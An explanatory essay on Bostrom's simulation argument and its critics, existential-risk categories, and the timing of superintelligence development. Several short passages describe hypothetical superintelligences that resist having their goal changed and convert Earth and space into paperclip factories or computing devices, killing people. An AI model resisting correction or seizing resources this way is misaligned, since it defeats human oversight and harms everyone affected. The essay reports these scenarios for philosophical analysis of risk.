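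Suppose each interested civilization runs a million simulations, which would take the planet-sized computer about fifteen seconds. If 1% of civilizations become posthuman and 1% of those are interested, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and 100/101, or about 99%, of people are simulated. If both fractions are 0.1%, the product is 1, and half are simulated. With a trillion simulations each and the same 0.1% fractions, 99.9999% of people would be simulated. The more simulations an interested civilization can run, the rarer such civilizations must be for most people to be unsimulated.

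Even without extinction, f_P could be tiny if civilizations remained near our level for a very long time, or collapsed and never recovered, so a low f_P does not mean that our own end is near. For f_I to be tiny, posthuman civilizations would have to be very similar. They might all decide that creating people who suffer is wrong, but they would also have to enforce a ban, because a few wealthy enthusiasts could run an enormous number of simulations. Or posthumans might lose interest in such simulations because they have nothing to learn from their ancestors and have easier ways to enjoy themselves. Bostrom infers that if f_I is tiny, posthuman societies contain almost no rich, independent people who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them.

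### The bland indifference principle

Bostrom uses a "bland indifference principle" to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to the probability that you are. Under this principle, if you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information suggesting that your own experiences are more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, you should believe with probability x that you are simulated. He compares this to a stretch of "junk" DNA with no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it and you have not been tested, you should be 60% confident that you carry it, even though you differ from everyone else in many ways.

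Bostrom thinks the bland indifference principle is a much weaker assumption than the premise of the doomsday argument, which treats people as random humans even though they know which century they live in. The bland principle applies only to people who cannot tell which group they are in, like the prisoners in the painted cells, and he supports it with the same argument about bets.

In 2019 the podcaster Joe Rogan pressed Bostrom on whether we might come first, before anyone has built the simulations. We might, but simulated people can't tell whether they came first either, and if everyone guessed that they did, almost everyone would be wrong.

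In *Are You a Sim?*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2003) accepts for the sake of argument that simulated people will vastly outnumber humans, but denies that we must therefore think we are probably simulated. He imagines a rational woman called Rat who stubbed her toe last night while rocking in a chair, drinking vodka and watching baseball. She is confident no one else has had quite that experience. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had it or a simulated person who has not. Since almost nobody has had it, nearly all simulated people are sumans, and so are most people. If Rat applied the principle to both properties, she would conclude that she is probably simulated and probably a suman. But she knows she had the experience, so she can be a suman only if she is human, not simulated.

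Weatherson concludes that the principle is plausible only as a rule for the probabilities one assigns before considering one's own evidence. If so, Bostrom needs a further premise, that our evidence is equally likely whether we are human or simulated. Weatherson replies that having no reason to think the evidence favours one side is different from having a reason to think it is neutral. He adds that, on some theories of evidence, a person who sees a real dagger has evidence that a simulated person lacks, even if their experiences feel exactly alike.

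Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, responded to both the contrived properties and these theories of evidence. He agreed that the principle applies only before one takes account of one's particular evidence, as Birch (2012) notes in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*. He also denied reviving the old puzzle of how we know we are not brains in vats. That puzzle starts from doubt, whereas he starts from our ordinary picture of the world and argues that it gives us specific reasons to take simulations seriously.

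The suman example is weaker than it looks. Suppose nine tenths of people are simulated. Rat's evening would be neutral evidence about whether she is a suman only if such evenings were 81 times as common per head among humans as among simulated people. It would be neutral about whether she is simulated as long as such evenings were equally common in both groups, as one would expect if the simulations copy human history. Weatherson's point about daggers is harder to answer. Someone who accepts those theories of evidence may remain confident of being human, though simulated people who felt the same confidence would all be mistaken.

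### A gap in the formula

The formula contains an error that nobody pointed out for eight years. It uses a single average, H, for all civilizations, but the simulations contain only the ancestors of the civilizations that run them. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki, a mathematician at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, showed that all three propositions could therefore be false at once.

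The formula can greatly overstate the share of people who are simulated. For example, 99 civilizations might become posthuman after a billion people have lived in each, and each might then run a thousand ancestor-simulations. One other civilization might never become posthuman but have ten million billion people live in it. The formula would give a simulated share of 99.9%, while the true share would be about 1%.

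Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two independent repairs. The first assumes that civilizations that run few or no simulations do not have astronomically more people before the posthuman stage than those that run many. A limit of a million to one is enough. If the simulating civilizations each had 100 billion such people, about as many as have lived on Earth, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion to exceed the limit. A steady population of 20 billion would take some 100 million years to reach that total, which seems ample time for a species like ours to die out or develop the technology.

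The second repair uses our place in history. We live close to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor, in the early 1970s. Suppose you rank everybody in your history by how close their birth was to that event, and your rank is one billion. Each history has at most one person with that rank, however long it lasts, so the huge populations of slow civilizations no longer matter. If simulated histories greatly outnumber real ones, most people with your rank are simulated.

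*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, an unpublished manuscript, reports errors in both repairs and argues that the corrected versions are much less impressive. It also objects to vague terms of magnitude. This objection has some merit, because how close to zero a fraction must be depends on the number of simulations. The first repair still excludes cases like the one above, unless civilizations differ in population far more than we have reason to expect.

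### Could anyone afford a convincing world?

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza disputed the estimate of computing power. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza 2025) calculates the minimum energy that three kinds of simulation would need. Storing the visible universe down to the Planck length, the smallest scale in present physics, would take more energy than that universe contains. Starting a simulation of the Earth alone at that resolution would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of a star cluster into energy, and each further time step would take roughly as much again.

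Vazza's third simulation is of Earth at a coarser resolution, just detailed enough to track the high-energy neutrinos that pass through the planet and reach the IceCube detector at the South Pole. Storing it would take only about as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes. But the time steps would have to be so short that even a black hole used as a computer would need geological ages to simulate one second. He concludes that no universe with our physics could simulate ours.

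Bostrom replies to this objection in the FAQ that simulators need only make the world appear real to the people inside it. Computer games draw only what the player can see, and our brains produce dreams that convince us while we sleep. On this view, the simulators could invent the IceCube readings without simulating a neutrino's journey through the Earth.

Vazza had anticipated part of this reply. He argues that many people sharing one consistent world need a common model of it, and that once some of them do physics experiments, the model "quickly escalates" into a detailed Earth. Edge and Brown (2026), in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, object that he does not argue for this step, and say that the world has to be consistent only where somebody checks. In a social-media post, Vazza (2026) stood by his conclusion and said he had tested the versions of the hypothesis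 that physics can test. He grants that his limits do not rule out a simulation of a single mind. Bostrom had already considered such simulations, and calculated that most simulated people would live in them only if they outnumbered ancestor-simulations by about 100 billion to one.

Vazza's calculation therefore rules out a kind of simulation that Bostrom never proposed, but Bostrom has not calculated how much computation it would take to fake a consistent world for scientists who compare their results. Even if the surroundings took a thousand times as much computation as the brains, the planet-sized computer could still run more than sixty histories a second.

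Vazza also concedes that a universe with very different physical constants could simulate ours. We could therefore still be in a simulation, but this does not support Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom bases his estimates of computing power on the physics we observe.

### Can simulated people trust their evidence?

If we are simulated, the physics we observe may differ from that of the universe that contains the computer. Our evidence about planet-sized computers would then apply only to the simulation. Bostrom replies that the conclusion follows either way. If we are not simulated, our evidence is sound and the argument holds. If we are, the third proposition is true.

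The philosopher Jonathan Birch disputes the second half of this. Our simulators might live in a universe where simulating one person takes a computer the size of a galaxy. That person would be simulated, but almost nobody else would be. Bostrom words the third proposition in two ways. In the paper's abstract, it is that *we* are almost certainly simulated, and his reply works. In the conclusion, it is that almost everyone like us is simulated, and the argument then needs a fourth option, that we are simulated in a world where few people are.

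Birch argues that, with this option included, we can conclude nothing about how probable it is that we are simulated. He changes the DNA example so that only people without the sequence reliably learn how common it is. Suppose you hear that 60% of people have it. That figure is right if you lack the sequence but may be far off in either direction if you have it, so it is no longer clear that you should be at least 60% confident of having it. He also finds it odd to assume that we have good evidence about the ultimate limits of computers but none about whether our hands are physical.

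A real computer must be at least as powerful as any computer simulated on it, so the computers in our world set a minimum for the power of real ones. That minimum is too low to answer Birch's objection, because nobody has built a computer the size of a planet. The objection succeeds against the step from the three propositions to a definite probability that we are simulated, but it leaves a weaker result for those who trust their science. If our physics is right about computers, then few civilizations become posthuman, or few posthumans care to simulate their ancestors, or almost everyone like us is simulated.

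### How probable did Bostrom think it was?

In both the draft and the published paper, Bostrom advised readers to divide their confidence "roughly evenly" among the three propositions, which would make the probability that we are simulated about one third. The bland indifference principle does not support this division. It concerns which observer one is, and Bostrom warns that it does not prescribe indifference between theories of what the world is like. An even split also depends on how one counts the possibilities, since someone who listed extinction and permanent stagnation separately would give simulation a probability of one quarter.

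According to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a later paper in *Analysis*, Bostrom put the probability at around 20% in 2005. In the 2025 FAQ, he assigns it a "substantial probability" but prefers not to give a number, partly to avoid suggesting false precision. This is more cautious than the 2003 advice but compatible with it, so it does not show that he changed his mind. He still thinks we have no very strong evidence for or against any of the three propositions. He has noticed that people who accept the argument often declare one of the propositions obviously true but disagree about which, and he considers many of them overconfident.

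If we learned that almost every civilization destroys itself on the way to advanced technology, we would have less reason to think we are simulated. If we came close to posthuman technology and saw no such danger, we would have more reason to think so. And if we began to run ancestor-simulations ourselves, Bostrom thinks we would have to conclude that we are almost certainly in one. For now, he sees little reason for anyone to live differently, and recommends brushing one's teeth and being kind to people and animals. In the 2003 paper, he suggested that we may hope we are simulated, because that would make it less probable that humanity will die out before it becomes posthuman.

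## Existential risk and the choice between speed and safety

The simulation argument leaves open the possibility that civilizations like ours almost always fail before becoming posthuman. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom had already listed ways ours might fail. He sorts risks by scope and intensity. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, genocide is local but terminal for its victims, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that they threaten to destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom notes that a Nazi-style world regime lasting ten years would be horrible but not existential, since humanity could eventually recover.

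He divides existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- A bang is a sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life. For example, someone might release self-replicating machines the size of bacteria that eat the biosphere.
- In a crunch, human life continues but can never become posthuman. Civilization might collapse, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild it because their ancestors had used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach.
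- In a shriek, a posthuman world arises but realizes only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. The few people who controlled the first superintelligence might impose their own values on everybody else.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually loses the things we value. Minds that run on computers can copy themselves almost instantly, and those that waste nothing on play or other unproductive pursuits might crowd out the rest.

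Societies learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and reactor accidents by living through them. This method fails for existential risks because nobody would be left to learn from the first mistake. Bostrom adds that our institutions and our sense of fear developed in response to smaller dangers. Markets also supply too little protection, since a country that reduces an existential risk pays for it alone while everyone shares the benefit.

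We must therefore judge such risks in advance, from what we know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because nobody could be sure of that before the test.

### How likely is disaster?

Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. In his rough ranking of "bangs", or sudden disasters that cause extinction, the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of our simulation and a badly programmed superintelligence. Asteroids were near the bottom, because our species has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with the technologies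 it is about to invent.

He also considered indirect evidence, such as the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial civilizations. This absence implies that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization visible across space must be extremely improbable. Robin Hanson called this step the Great Filter. We may have already been lucky enough to pass it, for example at the origin of life, but if it lies ahead, we should expect to fail to become such a civilization. Bostrom concluded that discovering independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, because it would make one of the early steps look easy.

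He called the 25% his "subjective opinion" and did not calculate it from any of this. It has no time limit, which makes it hard to compare with later estimates. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) collects three estimates that run to 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that civilization would collapse, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for human extinction.

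These figures do not confirm one another, since they concern different events. Humanity might recover from a collapse, and Ord's figure includes permanent dystopias. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's figure as the chance of extinction. They also doubt its AI component, because Ord relied on a survey of machine-learning researchers. The estimates are good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but weak evidence of its size. Bostrom says that even a probability of 1% would be enough to justify studying the subject.

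### What to do about it

Bostrom offers a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. No act can exclude every existential disaster, so someone who followed maximin would act as if the end were coming. One weakness of maxipok is that it ignores every other difference between outcomes. It ranks an 81% chance of avoiding disaster above an 80% chance, even if the extra percentage point means a century of worldwide poverty. Bostrom acknowledges other moral aims and presents the rule only as a help in setting priorities.

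Bostrom's main policy proposal is differential technological development, in which governments influence the order in which technologies arrive. He thinks a technology with large commercial potential probably cannot be stopped, and that a single breach of a ban on a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. He argues that governments should speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective gear, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Defences against nanobots should be in place before many countries can build nanobots.

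It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Bostrom expected that we could divert an approaching asteroid with a nuclear-armed rocket. But according to Thorstad, leading researchers on existential risk now advise against developing such methods, because someone could also use them to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

Bostrom's most contentious proposal is that countries may sometimes attack another country that has not yet used violence. He imagines that a laboratory has built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, that designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet, and that no defence will be ready in time. Most countries agree to restrict and monitor assemblers, but one refuses. If persuasion and pressure fail, he argues, the others may use force against it. They should use no more than necessary, and perhaps compensate its people afterwards.

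If the facts are as Bostrom describes them, his conclusion is hard to disagree with, because otherwise everyone would probably die, including the people of the country that refused. But he assumes facts that a real government would have to infer from uncertain intelligence. In 2003, a year after he published the paper, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Bostrom wanted the public to accept the principle in advance so that democracies could act before there was visible proof of the danger, but this would also make it easier to start a war by mistake.

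### Superintelligence as a danger and a remedy

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom describes a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He gave a more famous example the following year in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where a superintelligence's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. It could do this without hating humans, and Bostrom warns against assuming that artificial minds would have human motives.

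Bostrom's remedy is to make friendliness towards people the machine's top goal from the start. He thinks such a machine would stay friendly for the same reason that the paperclip machine would keep making paperclips, which is that changing its goal would make it less likely to achieve its current one. The argument applies only to a machine with a clearly specified top goal, which is why he recommends building one that way. Today's leading AI systems acquire their behaviour through training and have no such explicit goal, so developers cannot rely on this argument.

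Despite the danger, Bostrom wanted superintelligence developed "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that we would have to face its risks sooner or later, and that it could help protect us from other technologies, whereas nanotechnology would do little to protect us from superintelligence. For example, if each technology had a 20% chance of destroying us, developing nanotechnology first would give us a 64% chance of surviving both (0.8 × 0.8). Developing superintelligence first would give us an 80% chance if it then removed the danger from nanotechnology.

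Hurrying loses its advantage if it raises the risk from superintelligence above 36%, so the conclusion depends on how much the extra time would reduce that risk. It also depends on how soon the other danger, destructive nanobots, will arrive. They remain hypothetical more than twenty years later, while AI has advanced enormously. This weakens the argument for haste unless another threat, such as engineered viruses, replaces nanotechnology.

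### What a delay costs

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom considers a different reason for hurrying. Stars are shining on empty space, and an advanced civilization could use their energy to support worthwhile lives. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars, and that a civilization could get 10⁴² operations a second from the resources of each. A human brain needs at most about 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could run at once is therefore

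10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. Readers who doubt that computers can be conscious may count biological humans instead. With ten billion people around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

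Bostrom concludes that total utilitarians should put safety ahead of faster technological progress. They want the largest possible sum of well-being, including that of people who would exist only if we act in certain ways, so faster progress can seem more valuable to them than almost anything else they could work for. But a delay loses only the time before space colonization begins, while an existential disaster loses the whole future. If that future would last a billion years at a roughly constant value per year, a total utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Any delay we could realistically cause would be far shorter. The conclusion also holds for non-utilitarian views on which a significant part of what is good adds up across people and does not lose much value by being far in the future.

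### People who are alive now

The result changes on a person-affecting view, under which our obligations are to people who exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create happy people is no loss. If nobody now alive will live to see space colonized, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom considers this a huge disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. He also thinks we should give at least a 1% chance to breakthroughs that would let some living people survive to enjoy a posthuman future, perhaps for billions of years. Present people would then have an enormous stake in the future, which they could lose by dying of old age or in a catastrophe.

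About 150,000 people died every day in the early 2000s, or 0.9% of the world's population a year. If what matters is the share of living people who reach that future, reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of little more than a year. A total utilitarian would accept a delay of ten million years for the same reduction.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returns to the question from a person-affecting perspective only. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which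 is true if the risk that AI kills everyone is below 97%.

That calculation compares only launching now with never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save fewer lives than other causes of death would take in that year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is about 19%. In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy. He therefore favours being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years.

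The formula overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but at the 170,000 deaths a day he cites, only about 0.75% of living people die each year. Most people alive now will die later, so the first years of waiting would bring roughly a third of the deaths he assumes.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In the online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not call the person-affecting stance correct or endorse it all things considered. He had planned to analyse the timing from the impersonal side too, but when he posted the paper he said that he had put this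 off and might never do it. The omission matters a great deal because, by his own argument of 2003, anyone who gives much weight to the interests of possible future people should accept far longer delays than any of these, provided that they reduce the risk.

### Would it be a disaster to stay human?

Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge object that he built transhumanist values into the concept of existential risk. They point out that if humans lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress, Bostrom would class this as an existential disaster, alongside extinction in a nuclear war. They think few people would share that judgement. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of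 Life*, Beard and Torres likewise describe the first wave of research on existential risk as explicitly transhumanist.

The objection is correct about the 2002 paper. The one-sentence definition of existential risk mentions only "potential", but Bostrom defines a crunch as a permanent failure to become posthuman, and he says that failing to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster. Under maxipok, avoiding the peaceful billion years is as important as avoiding the nuclear war.

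Much of his advice holds without this assumption. He considered bangs, such as engineered plagues and nuclear war, much more probable than crunches, and people who don't want to become posthuman still have good reason to prevent them. The assumption matters most for proposals to give up a dangerous technology permanently. Someone content with human life as it is can treat a permanent ban on superintelligence as a safe option if it would hold, but for Bostrom the ban could itself be one of the disasters to avoid.

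Ord tried to make the concept more neutral by speaking of humanity's long-term potential and leaving people to decide what that potential is once they are safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is, and they credit Bostrom with at least stating his values openly. They would study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. This approach works well for asteroids and viruses, but it leaves out permanent tyranny, which most people would also count among the worst outcomes and which nobody can identify without a value judgement.

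### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's trade of a ten-million-year delay for a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk assumes that humanity will last for a very long time if it escapes the present dangers. Thorstad shows how much the trade depends on this assumption. Suppose each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives the present century, the expected total value is v/r, counting this century. If r is 20%, that is the value of only five centuries. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 1% of five centuries, or five years.

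When the risk of extinction is high in every century, reducing this century's risk by a percentage point is worth less, because humanity will probably die out in one of the next few centuries anyway. Even a very low risk adds up. *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*, a reply to another of Thorstad's papers, gives the example of a 0.001% chance of extinction every thousand years. Over a billion years, the chance of survival falls to less than one in 20,000.

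Thorstad concludes that people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value need to assume a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. He tests this with an action that cuts the present century's risk from 20% to 18%. The action is worth 160 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, but three centuries if the danger lasts twenty. He compares the shorter danger to facing a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend, when a person should do everything possible to survive. He compares the longer one to facing that chance every day for a year, when the person might as well enjoy the time that remains.

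One reply is that later centuries could be worth far more than ours. Thorstad models this by letting value grow in proportion to time or to its square, and finds that it helps little when the risk is 20% per century. But Bostrom's figures imply a much larger jump. The resources of a single star could run 10²⁵ minds, about 10¹⁵ times as many as there are people today. If humanity could reach that stage in five centuries, it would have a 33% chance of getting there at a constant risk of 20% per century, and the expected value would be astronomical. This reply requires believing that computers can be conscious and that so many extra lives would be correspondingly good.

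Other replies give reasons to expect the danger to pass. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the risk comes mainly from new technology, not consumption, and that countries tend to underspend on protection that benefits everyone. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees that tackling one risk at a time will not be enough and looks to settlement beyond Earth for safety. Distant colonies would not all die in the same pandemic or asteroid strike, though a hostile superintelligence might pursue them.

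Bostrom had assumed something like a time of perils from the beginning. His 25% was a minimum for all time, not just one century, and anyone who gives humanity a substantial chance of lasting a billion years must believe that the risk per century will become tiny. In *Existential Risks*, he says this security could come from a singleton, a single agent at the highest level of organization, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He introduces the singleton as a way to prevent whimpers and leaves open whether one will form. Thorstad does not try to refute the idea that AI could end the perilous period this way, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper.
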